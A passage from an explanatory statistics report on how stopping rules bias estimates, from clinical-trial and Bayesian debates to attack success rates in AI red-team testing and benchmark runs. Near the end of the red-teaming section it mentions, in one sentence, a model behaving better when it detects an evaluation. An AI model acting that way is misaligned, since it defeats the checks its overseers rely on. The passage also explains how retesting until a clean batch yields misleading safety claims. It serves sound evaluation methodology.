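| Minimum-variance conditionally unbiased | 17.2 | 7.1 |
| Conditional maximum likelihood | 19.1 | 7.3 |

The minimum-variance conditionally unbiased estimate applies the Rao–Blackwell method from the previous section to the second-stage result instead of the first-stage result. It averages the second-stage result over all the ways the final data could have been divided between the two stages without stopping the trial.

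The median-unbiased, Whitehead and minimum-variance unbiased estimates are 2% to 7% lower than the naive one, while the last two conditional estimates are 26% and 39% higher. Robertson and colleagues explain that MUSEC's data were rather extreme, since the first-stage advantage of 14.4 points was close to the boundary of 15.8 and well above the second-stage advantage of 11.4. A reader could still find the conditional estimates hard to accept, because they are 17 and 19 points, higher than the advantage in either stage. The second stage had only 79 patients, so its result is very uncertain, but it gives no evidence that chance lowered the first-stage result.

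Robertson and colleagues then simulated many trials of the same design. Among trials that continued, which are the ones the conditional method was designed for, the naive estimate averaged 11.3 points when the true advantage was 14. The conditionally unbiased estimate averaged 14.0 and the conditional maximum likelihood estimate 15.4. But the conditionally unbiased estimate varied almost twice as much as the naive one, so removing the bias made a single trial's estimate less accurate. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 7.1 points, compared with 4.7 for the naive estimate. The naive estimate also had the smaller typical error when the true advantage was 10 or 18 points.

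## Bayesian estimates and whether the stopping rule matters

The corrections described so far make little or no use of how common large leads are. If few new models beat their predecessors by 16 points, a reader has reason to doubt a reported 16-point lead even before learning that the run stopped early. A Bayesian analysis includes this knowledge in the estimate.

A Bayesian estimate starts from a *prior*, which is how plausible each possible true lead was before the run. Multiplying each true lead's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling so the total is 1, gives the *posterior*, which is how plausible each true lead is after the run.

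Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation, or spread, of 5 points. About two-thirds of new models would then be within 5 points of the old one, in either direction. If τ is the spread of the prior and s the standard error of the observed lead, the posterior is also a bell curve, with

posterior mean = (s² × prior centre + τ² × observed lead) / (s² + τ²)

After 100 questions, s and τ are both 5, so the estimate is 8 points, halfway between zero and the observed lead of 16. Statisticians call this pull towards a more typical value *shrinkage*. The posterior standard deviation is 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 1 to 15. If a run finished all 200 questions with a 16-point lead, the estimate would shrink less, to 10.7, because it would be based on more data.

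### Why the stopping rule drops out

The calculation didn't use the stopping boundary. The British statistician George Barnard first suggested in 1947 that the stopping rule was irrelevant, as he recalls in a discussion reprinted in *George Barnard's birthday*, a post by the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. Under what became known as the *stopping rule principle*, the same results provide the same evidence, whatever rule ended the data collection. This follows from the broader likelihood principle, the subject of Berger and Wolpert's monograph *The Likelihood Principle* (1988). Under that principle, all the evidence the data provide about an unknown quantity is in its likelihood.

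The argument is short. The probability of a whole run is a product of two parts:

likelihood = (probability of the results, given the true lead) × (probability of the decision to stop, given the results)

Under the team's rule, the results determine whether it stops, so the second part equals 1 for every possible true lead. If a manager stops only 30% of the time on seeing such a result, the second part is 0.3 for every true lead. Either way it is a constant, so the rescaling removes it. The previous section split the same likelihood into the chance of stopping early and the likelihood among runs that stop, which both depend on the boundary even though their product doesn't.

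Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, prove this for any design in which each decision depends only on the data already collected. They also give a design that breaks this condition, in which an investigator collects all the planned data, finds the point where the running average was highest, and discards everything after it. A team would be doing the same if it asked 200 questions and reported only those up to the point where B looked best. The usual posterior would then be wrong because the cut-off depended on answers the team left out.

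### When the estimate of 8 is correct

If a laboratory makes 100,000 comparisons whose true leads follow the prior exactly, about 2,400 of them stop early. The reported leads in those comparisons average 16.6 points, while the true leads average 8.3. Among those with a reported lead of 16 points, the true lead averages 8.

A second laboratory might always ask 200 questions but note the lead after the first 100. Among its comparisons with a 16-point lead at that stage, the true lead also averages 8 points. Deciding to stop can't change the true lead of a model that is already 16 points ahead, so the two laboratories have the same mixture of good models and lucky ones. Over many comparisons drawn from the prior, the posterior matches how often each true lead occurs, a property called *calibration*.

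The estimate is still biased if the true lead is held fixed, as it has been throughout the running example.

| True lead | Mean reported lead among early stops | Mean Bayesian estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 | 7.7 | +7.7 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 8.0 | +3.0 |
| 10 | 16.8 | 8.4 | −1.6 |
| 15 | 18.4 | 9.2 | −5.8 |

When B's true lead is 5 points, the Bayesian estimate after an early stop is 3 points too high on average, compared with 11 for the naive estimate. The errors in the last column cancel only if each true lead occurs with its prior probability. Shrinkage also lowers the estimates from completed runs, so the Bayesian estimate averages only 3.4 points over all runs with a true lead of 5.

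A Bayesian estimate with a *flat prior*, which treats every possible lead as equally plausible, exaggerates exactly as much as the naive estimate. As the prior's spread grows, the weight on the observed lead approaches 1. A spread of 50 points shrinks an observed lead of 16 to 15.8, and a flat prior leaves it at 16. If the true lead is 5, the flat-prior estimate has the full conditional bias of 11 points, and its 95% interval contains the true lead in only 31% of early stops.

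### The dispute over error rates

An example from Donald Berry, retold by Senn, makes the frequentist position look odd. Two researchers run the same trial and get identical data, but one of them checks the results halfway through before continuing. At the end, her colleague can claim a significant result and she can't, because her interim look used up part of the permitted error rate. In the running example, this would happen with a final lead of 1.97 standard errors, which passes the ordinary threshold of 1.96 but not the 1.977 that the design with an interim look requires.

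Mayo finds it odder to say that the stopping rule doesn't matter. Her post *Blogging the likelihood principle* (2012) describes a researcher who keeps adding observations until the result reaches 1.96 standard errors, which happens at the 169th. Another researcher plans 169 observations from the start and gets the same result. Under the stopping rule principle, their evidence is equal. But if there is no effect, the first researcher was certain to reach 1.96 eventually, while the second had a 5% chance. Edwards, Lindman and Savage, whom Mayo quotes in *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), accepted this consequence and held that the data mean the same even if the stopping criterion was sure to be met eventually.

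For frequentists, whether a result counts as evidence depends partly on the error rate of the method that produced it. *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) gives Mayo's version of this view, in which the relevant error rate is the chance of a nominally significant result at any look up to the one at which the trial stopped. She worries about cases like the running example. If A and B are equally good, every run that stops early produces a 95% Bayesian interval that excludes zero, even with the sensible prior, because a lead of 14 points already puts the bottom of the interval just above zero.

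A Bayesian would reply that equal models rarely produce such a run and, under this prior, account for very few of the runs that occur. Anyone who thinks exact equality is a serious possibility should give it its own probability. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) explains that doing so also controls the frequentist error rate in simple cases. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable and "no difference" specifies a single distribution, the chance of ever reaching odds of 20 to 1 against "no difference" when it is true is at most 5%, however often the team checks the results.

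Peter Armitage, whose calculations exposed the problem of repeated looks, agreed that posterior probabilities don't depend on a stopping rule. He called this "quite clear" in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, a discussion published in 1962. The disagreement was over whether this counts in favour of posterior probabilities. Barnard came to doubt how widely the principle applies, and *Barnard, background info/ intentions* (2012) describes him as a frequentist by the time Mayo knew him, in the 1980s or later.

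Mayo also argues, in *George Barnard's birthday* (2017), that it makes no sense to favour preregistration while denying that optional stopping affects the evidence. This is a strong point against anyone who values preregistration only as a record of the stopping rule. But preregistration also reveals discarded runs and switched outcomes, which change the likelihood, so a Bayesian has good reason to want a registered plan.

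Some statisticians have tried to reach the frequentist answer by Bayesian reasoning. Senn remarks that Berry's two researchers must have had different priors or different goals, or they would have designed the same trial. Kristensen and Parner model this idea. In their simulated study, the true effect is 2, and the second investigator will stop halfway if the average exceeds 1. Both investigators end with an average of 0.88, and the usual analysis gives each of them an estimate of 0.89. But if investigators tend to set higher thresholds when the true effect is larger, continuing past the halfway point suggests a high threshold and therefore a large effect, and the second investigator's estimate rises to 1.62. Stopping early would lower the estimate by the same reasoning.

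Kristensen and Parner conclude that the stopping rule is irrelevant only if the threshold carries no information about the effect. They quote the statistician Frank Harrell as overlooking this when he wrote that "the stopping rule is unimportant when interpreting the final evidence". But their correction averages over thresholds the investigator might have used. When the threshold is in the protocol, a reader can adjust the prior for whatever the choice of threshold reveals about the effect, and the fact that the team stopped then gives no more information. Harrell's position holds in that case, though the reader has to consider why the team chose 14 points.

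### Priors that fail under optional stopping

De Heide and Grünwald were responding to the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who had argued in 2014 that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians. Rouder simulated 20,000 data sets with no effect and 20,000 for which he drew the effect from the prior. He stopped each one when the odds between the two hypotheses reached 10 to 1, or after 25 observations. Among data sets that ended at any given odds, the ratio of those with an effect to those without roughly matched the odds, so the odds were calibrated.

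De Heide and Grünwald repeated this kind of simulation with a fixed effect. In their example, wheat grows to 1 metre with the old fertiliser and 1.3 metres with the new one. When the sample size was fixed at 10, the stated odds were only slightly off. With optional stopping, they were on average much higher than the actual odds. Other fixed effects gave the same result. De Heide and Grünwald also sort priors into four types by how they behave.

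| Type | Example | Under optional stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The standard prior for an unknown noise level that both hypotheses share | No problem |
| I | A fixed default prior for the size of the effect | Calibrated if effects really follow the prior, but not at a fixed effect |
| II | A regression prior that changes as observations are added | Unclear which version of the prior to use |
| III | A prior whose form depends on the stopping rule | May no longer be a proper probability distribution |

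The problem with Type I errors is the same bias as in the earlier table, measured in odds instead of points. It doesn't contradict Rouder's result, because only Rouder drew the effects from the prior. Whether the problem matters depends on whether anyone believes the prior. The Cauchy distribution, a common default prior for effect sizes, has such heavy tails that it gives a new fertiliser a more than 1 in 20 chance of making two-metre corn grow to eight metres or more.

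Offering someone a bet can test whether they believe a prior. Jeffreys' prior, the usual default for a pass rate, makes a rate within 1 point of 0% or 100% about ten times as probable as one between 49% and 51%. Someone who believes this prior should accept a bet that pays 11 cents in the first case and costs a dollar in the second. De Heide and Grünwald offered this bet to several Bayesians who use the prior, and most refused.

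Their argument allows an exception for the *subjective* Bayesian, whose prior expresses real beliefs and who would take such bets. Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage had this kind of analysis in mind when they defended optional stopping. De Heide and Grünwald reply that even the founders of the subjective school considered any stated prior approximate, and that conclusions are more sensitive to the prior under optional stopping than with a fixed sample.

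### Dawid's selection paradox

Early stopping is one way of selecting a result because it is large. Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that Bayesian estimates seem to ignore every kind of selection. If a laboratory tests ten drugs and reports the best, the posterior for that drug is the same as if it had tested no others.

In *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, Senn (2008) used simulation to test whether selecting the best performer changes the correct estimate of its true effect. He drew true effects from a bell curve and added noise with four times the variance, so the correct estimate is a fifth of the observed effect. In 500 runs he picked one of ten drugs at random, and in another 500 he picked the drug with the largest observed effect. The fitted ratio of true to observed effect was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the best performers. The best performers had higher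 observed effects, but a given observed effect corresponded to about the same true effect, on average, in both groups.

*Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) explains that a bell-curve prior is equivalent to having already seen the true effects of thousands of drugs, so nine more noisy results add almost nothing. But that prior knowledge is only assumed, and Dawid warned in a comment on Senn's post that sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated" when one chooses what to estimate after seeing the data.

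The two laboratories in the section on clinical trials illustrate this. In the first, 10% of new models are better by 15 points, compared with 1% in the second. A reported lead of 16 points implies an average true lead of 12.1 in the first laboratory and 6.7 in the second. A prior's shape matters most for extreme results, which are the ones that stop a run. If the first laboratory replaced its real distribution with a bell curve of the same mean and spread, its estimate for a 16-point lead would be 9.1, which is 3 points too low. For a 5-point lead, the error would be only 1.1 points.

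Some kinds of selection do change the posterior. Senn gives the example of 200 measurements on a single drug, split at random into ten groups, with only the highest group average reported. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, describes Yekutieli's general distinction between drawing a new true effect each time and re-testing the same one until it gives a notable result. If the team kept repeating the comparison of A and B on fresh questions until a run stopped early, and reported only that run, the early stop would no longer be evidence that B is better, because every pair of models would eventually produce such a run. With the same bell-curve prior, a reported 16 would then imply an average true lead of about 0.4 points, not 8. A reader would need a posterior that allows for selection of the data, such as the one Harville (2022) proposes in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*.

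### Where a prior can come from

The obvious source for the prior is past effects of the same kind. A laboratory could record the lead after 100 questions in every earlier comparison, whether or not the run then stopped. The variance of those observed leads is the variance of the true leads plus the variance due to chance. If the observed leads have a variance of 50 and chance accounts for 25, the true leads have an estimated variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 points. Estimating the prior from the data in this way is called *empirical Bayes*.

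Estimating the prior from past comparisons takes a lot of them. With 20 comparisons and a true average known to be zero, variance estimates within the 95% range would shrink a 16-point lead to anywhere from 2.3 to 12.2 points. With 200 comparisons, the shrunken lead would be between 6.4 and 9.5 points. *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (Senn, 2012) similarly argues that, for drugs, matching the detail in a bell-curve prior would take dozens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of true effects. A laboratory also has to include the comparisons it never announced. If it used only those it stopped early, the prior would be centred near 17 points and would leave a 16-point lead almost unchanged.

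A *hierarchical model* also uses results from closely related models or treatments. Suppose B is one of five models built from the same base, and three-quarters of the prior variance is between such families. Under Senn's formula, B's 16-point lead becomes 6.1 if the other four models lead A by 2 points on average, and 9.9 if they lead by 10. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applies hierarchical models to AI evaluations. For trials of several treatments, Robertson and colleagues describe estimators that shrink the best result towards the average of all the treatments, although the basic version needs at least four treatments. Someone must decide how similar the related models or treatments are, and Senn calls the dependence on that choice "disturbing".

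When there are no comparable past effects, the prior has to come from judgement. For stopped trials, Hughes and Pocock proposed that investigators write down how plausible they consider different effects before the trial begins. According to Robertson and colleagues, Hughes and Pocock warned that an over-optimistic prior would shrink the estimate little or not at all, so the method suits investigators with realistic expectations.

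### What a wrong prior costs

Suppose the true leads are centred on zero with a spread of 5 points, but the team uses a different prior. The typical error below is the root mean squared error. The last column covers all comparisons after 100 questions, with no selection.

| Prior used | Estimate for a reported 16 | Average error, early stops | Typical error, early stops | Typical error, all comparisons |
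|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, spread 5 (correct) | 8.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Centre 0, spread 2.5 | 3.2 | −5.0 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Centre 0, spread 10 | 12.8 | +5.0 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Centre 10, spread 5 | 13.0 | +5.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Flat | 16.0 | +8.3 | 9.1 | 5.0 |

Getting the prior's spread wrong by a factor of two does little harm across all comparisons, but it nearly doubles the typical error after an early stop. This supports de Heide and Grünwald's claim that optional stopping makes a Bayesian analysis more fragile. Even so, after an early stop each of the wrong priors does better than the flat prior, and therefore better than the naive estimate. The simulated warfarin trials were similarly sensitive to what the experts assumed about new drugs.

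An enthusiastic development team might choose the prior centred on 10, which removes only 3 of the 16 points. Kristensen and Parner describe the common practice of analysing a trial under both a sceptical and an optimistic prior, each based on expert opinion. In the running example, the sceptical prior with a spread of 2.5 gives a lead of 3.2 points and the optimistic one gives 13. B is ahead under both, which is enough to choose it if the models cost the same. If B costs twice as much, the team needs either to find better evidence about how much new models usually improve or to run the second hundred questions.

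## Success rates when red-team testing ends on a success or a clean run

*Red-teaming* means attacking an AI system to see whether it will do something its developers don't want, such as answer a question it should refuse. If the aim is only to find a fault, testers can stop at the first success, because one success proves the fault exists. But testers also use their records to estimate how often attacks succeed, and the choice of when to stop can bias that estimate.

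The *attack success rate* is the share of red-team attempts, counted by a stated rule, that produce the unwanted behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers routinely compare these rates to claim that one system is safer than another, or that one attack method works better.

Suppose the team in the running example picks model B and then tests how often it answers requests it should refuse. The true success rate is 1% for every attempt, regardless of the results of other attempts.

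### Stopping at the first success

The team keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, which happens on attempt N, and reports a rate of 1/N. If p is the true rate, the chance that the first success comes on attempt n is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, since n − 1 failures must come before it. Multiplying each possible report by its chance and adding them up gives

mean reported rate = p × [1 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/3 + …]

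The series in brackets is a standard one for the logarithm, and it adds up to −ln(p)/(1 − p). Therefore

mean reported rate = −p × ln(p) / (1 − p)

| True rate | Mean reported rate | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 26% | 2.6 times |
| 1% | 4.7% | 4.7 times |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 6.9 times |

The exaggeration is worst for rare behaviour, which is often the kind that evaluators worry about most.

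With a true rate of 1%, half of all campaigns succeed by the 69th attempt, so the median reported rate is 1.4%, much closer to the true rate than the mean of 4.7%. The mean is higher because about a tenth of campaigns succeed within ten attempts and report 10% or more. Those campaigns contribute 2.9 of the mean's 4.7 percentage points. As in the model comparison, the shortest runs give the highest estimates, and pooling removes the bias. A thousand such campaigns would record 1,000 successes in about 100,000 attempts, or 1%.

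The number of attempts up to the first success is an unbiased estimate of 1/p, which is 100 here. The bias appears only when the team converts that number into a success rate. Both facts are exercises in the University of Oxford problem sheet *Prelims Statistics and Data Analysis* (2020). Reporting "first success on attempt 20" is therefore safer than reporting "a 5% success rate". A single success still leaves the rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 18% in this example.

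### Haldane's correction

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane met this problem when counting blood cells. In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945), he pointed out that a count of 1,000 cells might give an estimate of 20% for a common type, with a standard error of 1.3 points, which is more precise than many purposes require. The same count might give an estimate of 1% for a rare type, with a standard error of 0.31 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish it from an estimate of 2%. Someone who doesn't know the rate beforehand can't choose a suitable sample size.

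Haldane's solution was to keep counting until a chosen number of rare cells, r, had turned up. Statisticians call this *inverse sampling*. The naive estimate r/N is too high, but Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that

estimate = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

is unbiased when r is at least 2. The last attempt is always a success, whatever the true rate, because only a success can end the count. The correction leaves that attempt out of both totals.

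To check that this works, write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chance that success number r comes on attempt n is

C(n − 1, r − 1) × pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ

Multiplying this by (r − 1)/(n − 1) changes C(n − 1, r − 1) into C(n − 2, r − 2). The result is p times the chance that success number r − 1 comes on attempt n − 1. Those chances add up to 1 across all values of n, so the estimate averages exactly p.

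For a true rate of 1%, waiting for more successes has the following effects.

| Successes before stopping | Mean of the naive estimate | Typical error of the corrected estimate | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.93% | 1.9 points | 200 |
| 3 | 1.49% | under 1 point | 300 |
| 10 | 1.11% | under 0.36 points | 1,000 |
| 27 | 1.04% | under 0.2 points | 2,700 |

The bounds in the third column come from a result cited in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2010). For r of at least 3, the typical error is less than 1/√(r − 2) of the true rate, however rare the behaviour is. The paper also shows that ten successes are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an estimate within a factor of 1.88 of the truth, and that no estimator can guarantee a smaller factor. The team can therefore choose its relative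 precision in advance, but not how many attempts it will need. Ten successes take 1,000 attempts on average if the true rate is 1%, and 10,000 if it is 0.1%.

The correction fails for a team that stops at its first success. Let f(n) be the rate the team reports after succeeding on attempt n. For the reports to average p, this must hold for every possible p:

f(1) + f(2)(1 − p) + f(3)(1 − p)² + … = 1

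The only unbiased estimate is f(1) = 1 with every other f(n) equal to zero, as Lengyel points out in *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter*. The team would have to report a success rate of 100% if its first attempt succeeded and 0% if the first success came later, even though it had just watched the model misbehave. The *egeom* function in EnvStats, a package for the statistics language R, doesn't offer the unbiased estimate for a single observation.

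### Stopping whenever the record looks good

Haldane's method requires the team to choose r before it starts. A tester who is free to stop at any time can exaggerate the rate of even a common behaviour. Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins introduced a game in the 1960s that illustrates this. The player flips a fair coin repeatedly, stops whenever she likes, and scores the proportion of heads so far.

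Someone who flips a fair coin and chooses when to stop can average 75% heads with a simple plan. If the first flip is heads, she stops with 100%. Otherwise she keeps flipping until heads and tails are equal, which always happens eventually, and stops with 50%. Stopping the first time heads outnumber tails raises the average to π/4, or about 78.5%.

Häggström and Wästlund (2012), in *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game*, proved that the best possible strategy averages 79.3%. The game has no last flip to work backwards from, so they calculated lower and upper limits, starting from positions up to ten million flips into the game. For the lower limit, they credited the player with the current proportion of heads or one half, whichever was larger. For the upper limit, they used a bound on what the player could score if she could foresee every later flip. They then worked back to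 the start and found that the value lies between 0.792953 and 0.792956.

Under the best strategy, the player stops with 5 heads and 3 tails but continues with 6 heads and 4 tails. After many flips, she stops once the proportion of heads exceeds one half by about 0.42/√n, where n is the number of flips. This excess is only 0.84 standard errors, far below any usual threshold for significance, so a significance test would rarely detect her strategy.

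If someone flips a fair coin and stops as soon as heads lead, or after ten flips if they never do, the proportion of heads averages 74% over many runs. A red-team tester whose attacks succeed half the time could use the same rule to report an average success rate of 74%, with at most ten attempts per run, all recorded accurately. The problem also extends beyond coin flips. *On the Sn/n-Problem* (2019) reports that Aryeh Dvoretzky proved that a best stopping rule for maximizing the expected average exists whenever the observations are independent, follow the same distribution and have finite variance.

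### Testing until a batch comes back clean

Developers usually hope for a low success rate, and stopping can bias the rate in that direction too. Suppose a developer tests a system on 50 new prompts, patches it if any of them produces a failure, and repeats this until a batch comes back clean. The system fails on 2% of prompts, and the patches do nothing. The chance that it passes a batch is

0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36

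and the chance that it passes at least one of three batches is

1 − (1 − 0.36)³ = 0.74

The developer then publishes a failure rate of zero. On average, reaching a clean batch takes 137 prompts and produces 2.7 failures, which is still a 2% failure rate, but all the failures are in batches that the developer treats as out of date.

Leaving out the earlier failures is reasonable if the patch worked, since they came from a system that no longer exists, but they belong in the total if it didn't. A clean batch of 50 can't show whether the patch worked, because an unchanged system would pass more than a third of the time. The Bayesian argument that stopping rules don't matter applies to the whole record, so it doesn't help a reader who sees only the clean batch.

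Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends reporting an upper bound with every clean result. After n independent prompts with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes a batch of 50 prompts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 5.8%, which is more informative than "no failures observed". But the bound holds only for a single batch. A system that fails on 5.8% of prompts has a 5% chance of passing one batch and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. To keep that chance at 5%, a developer who allows three batches has to raise the bound to 7.8%.

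Larger batches make a faulty system less likely to pass. To keep a system with a 2% failure rate from passing more than 5% of the time, the developer needs 149 prompts for a single test, or 202 per batch if up to three batches are allowed. The required batch size soon becomes impractical for rarer failures. Kaur calculates that a system failing once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts. Three independent attempts on sets of that size would raise the chance of at least one pass to 93%.

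These calculations hold only if each batch uses new prompts. If the developer reuses the same 50, the patches may fix only the model's responses to those prompts. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding the harm itself, and a clean second run on the same prompts is evidence only that the model refuses those wordings.

### One attempt against the best of many

Even when testers record every attempt, two attack success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing them. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing, which they call *conceptual coherence*, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Their medical example compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. This comparison would not help determine which treatment is better, however many patients took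 part.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of this kind in a 2023 paper by Huang and co-authors, who reported success rates of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for an established one. For the established method, they had generated one response to each harmful request. For their own, they had generated 392, picked the most promising with an automatic scorer, and counted the request as a success if that response was harmful. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts with probability

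1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98

The 89% may therefore reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the method.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition on its own. They took 160 requests from another study and sampled 50 responses to each, unaltered, from one of that study's models. At least one response was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The study's best attack method had reached 88% by a similar measure, and most of the others were below 60%. The two results came from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable, but repetition is still a hard baseline to beat. The researchers also thought that many of the requests were not really harmful, which would inflate both figures.

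A reader can't convert a single-attempt rate into a best-of-many rate without knowing how much the chance of success varies between requests. If every request has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, nearly all will succeed at least once in 49 attempts. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the others never do, the single-attempt rate and the best-of-49 rate are both 20%. In an experiment with 100 requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that changing a model's settings left the single-attempt rate at around 20% in most cases, while the best-of-49 rate varied widely.

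These differences between requests also make pooling less useful. Suppose half the requests succeed on 50% of attempts and the other half on 1%, and testers try each request until it succeeds or they have made 50 attempts. The testers could report three quite different rates.

| Way of counting | Rate |
|---|---|
| Requests that succeed on the first attempt | 25.5% |
| Requests that succeed within 50 attempts | 70% |
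| All successes divided by all attempts | 3.4% |

The pooled rate is low because easy requests take only two attempts each on average, while hard ones take about 40. Pooling worked for model B because every attempt had the same 1% chance of success. The other two rates are unbiased for what they measure. Stopping at a success doesn't affect them because further attempts can't change whether the request succeeded on the first attempt or within 50.

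Errors in judging the responses can be more serious than any of this when real successes are rare. The formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for a single attempt is

measured rate = (share of real successes detected) × p + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged) × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge detects 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. If the true success rate is 1%, the measured rate is 2.9%, and a team that stops at the first flagged response has a 69% chance of having stopped on a false alarm. If the errors are independent, even a model that never produces a harmful response has a more than 99.9% chance of being flagged at least once in 392 attempts. A team that stops at the first success should therefore check it by hand before reporting it.

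None of these studies estimates how much stopping at a success or a clean batch has biased the rates reported from real campaigns. Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect of counting the best of many attempts, and Kaur calculated what different sample sizes can establish. The figures for model B and the patched system come from the formulas, and the corresponding figures in practice depend on how often testers stop in these ways.

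Measuring that would require complete logs, but published records are often far from complete. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments partly because existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. Kaur examined nine public documents on leading models and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. That rate comes from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive one.

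### When a whole campaign is one trial

The formulas for 1/N and (r − 1)/(N − 1) hold only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Skilled red-teamers' attempts don't meet these conditions, because they use each response to decide what to try next. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts this way has run only one trial.

If the expert succeeds on the hundredth attempt, a success rate of 1% is misleading, because she may have learned from the first 99 how to succeed every time. Haldane's correction doesn't help, because there is no constant rate for it to estimate. How attempts are counted matters just as much if she fails.

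| Result of 100 adaptive attempts | Wrongly counted as 100 trials | Counted as one campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the last attempt | Naive rate of 1% | Naive rate of 100% |
| No success | 95% upper bound of 3% | 95% upper bound of 95% |

The rates in the last column are for whole campaigns. To estimate such a rate, Kaur says, testers must start each campaign from the beginning with a different operator or random seed, and share nothing between campaigns. Testers can then apply Haldane's method to campaigns instead of attempts. If a team plans to stop after three successful campaigns and needs five to get them, the corrected estimate is 2/4, or 50%. This approach takes a lot of testing, and getting an upper bound below 5% on the success rate would take 59 unsuccessful campaigns in a row.

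A single unsuccessful campaign can still be strong evidence of safety if the procedure reliably exposes unsafe models. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It therefore fails against an unsafe model with probability 0.1 and against an acceptable one with probability 0.9, so an unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. The hundred attempts are still useful, since a longer campaign should catch more unsafe models. But a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a procedure a good test of safety. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five unsuccessful campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6.

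Retesting until a campaign fails to break the model also weakens this evidence. With up to three campaigns and patches that do nothing, an unsafe model has a 27% chance of surviving at least one, and an acceptable model is almost certain to. A reader who learns only that the model survived one of them should divide the odds that it is unsafe by 3.7 instead of nine.

To use these calculations on a real campaign, a laboratory must know how often its procedure succeeds against a model known to have the fault. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. The rate may also be too optimistic if the model under test behaves better when it detects an evaluation, because the procedure would catch fewer unsafe models than in the laboratory's check.

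## Benchmark runs cut short and best-of-several scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, so a benchmark run has a natural end, unlike a red-team campaign. A team can still cut the run short, or finish several runs and publish only the best score. Either choice can favour lucky results.

### Stopping on the lead or on precision

In the running example, the team stops after 100 questions if B leads by at least 14 points, and the leads it reports from runs stopped early average 16.0 points. If the team instead uses a precision-based rule, stopping once the estimated standard error of the lead falls to 5 points, nearly every run ends at around 100 questions, whichever model is ahead. The reported leads then average within 0.1 points of B's true lead of 5.

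The average isn't exactly right because of the link between score and scatter mentioned earlier. If a model's pass rate is p, its standard error after n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a model with a true rate of 90% reaches a given precision sooner in runs where it happens to score 92% than in runs where it scores 88%. Putting this link into the earlier covariance formula for the bias gives, approximately,

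bias ≈ (2p − 1) / (average number of questions)

If the team stops when the 95% interval is 5 points wide, a model with a true rate of 90% needs about 550 questions, and its score averages 90.14%. This bias of 0.14 points is too small to notice next to the standard error of 1.3 points, and it disappears at a true rate of 50%. The approximation fails when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%.

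### A precision rule tested on real runs

The UK AI Security Institute's program optstop applies a rule of this kind. As Pilditch describes it, the program fits a Bayesian model as answers come in and ends the run when the interval for the score is narrow enough. In the main test, the threshold was a 97% interval less than 5 points wide. The program also ends the run if the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking. It can also stop repeating a single question once the tested model's success rate on that question is clear.

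The program has a safeguard for rare successes. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, which makes the run continue for longer. Pilditch simulated a model that succeeded on 0.65% of attempts, raising the 1% cut-off so that the safeguard would apply. Without the safeguard, the run stopped after 120 attempts with an estimate of 2.7%, whereas with it the run continued to 910 attempts and the estimate was 0.8%. The early estimate was too high, although the formula above would predict one that was too low. The likely reason is that optstop's default prior is centred on a success rate of 50%.

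For the main test, Pilditch ran nine evaluations to the end and recorded where optstop would have stopped each one. Each evaluation had about 2,000 attempts, ten at each of 200 questions. Three evaluations scored answers as right or wrong, using established tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The other six scored writing tasks, either with ratings from 0 to 10 or on a continuous scale. Each type of score had one low, one middling and one high performer.

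| Type of score | Attempts saved | Average difference from the full run |
|---|---|---|
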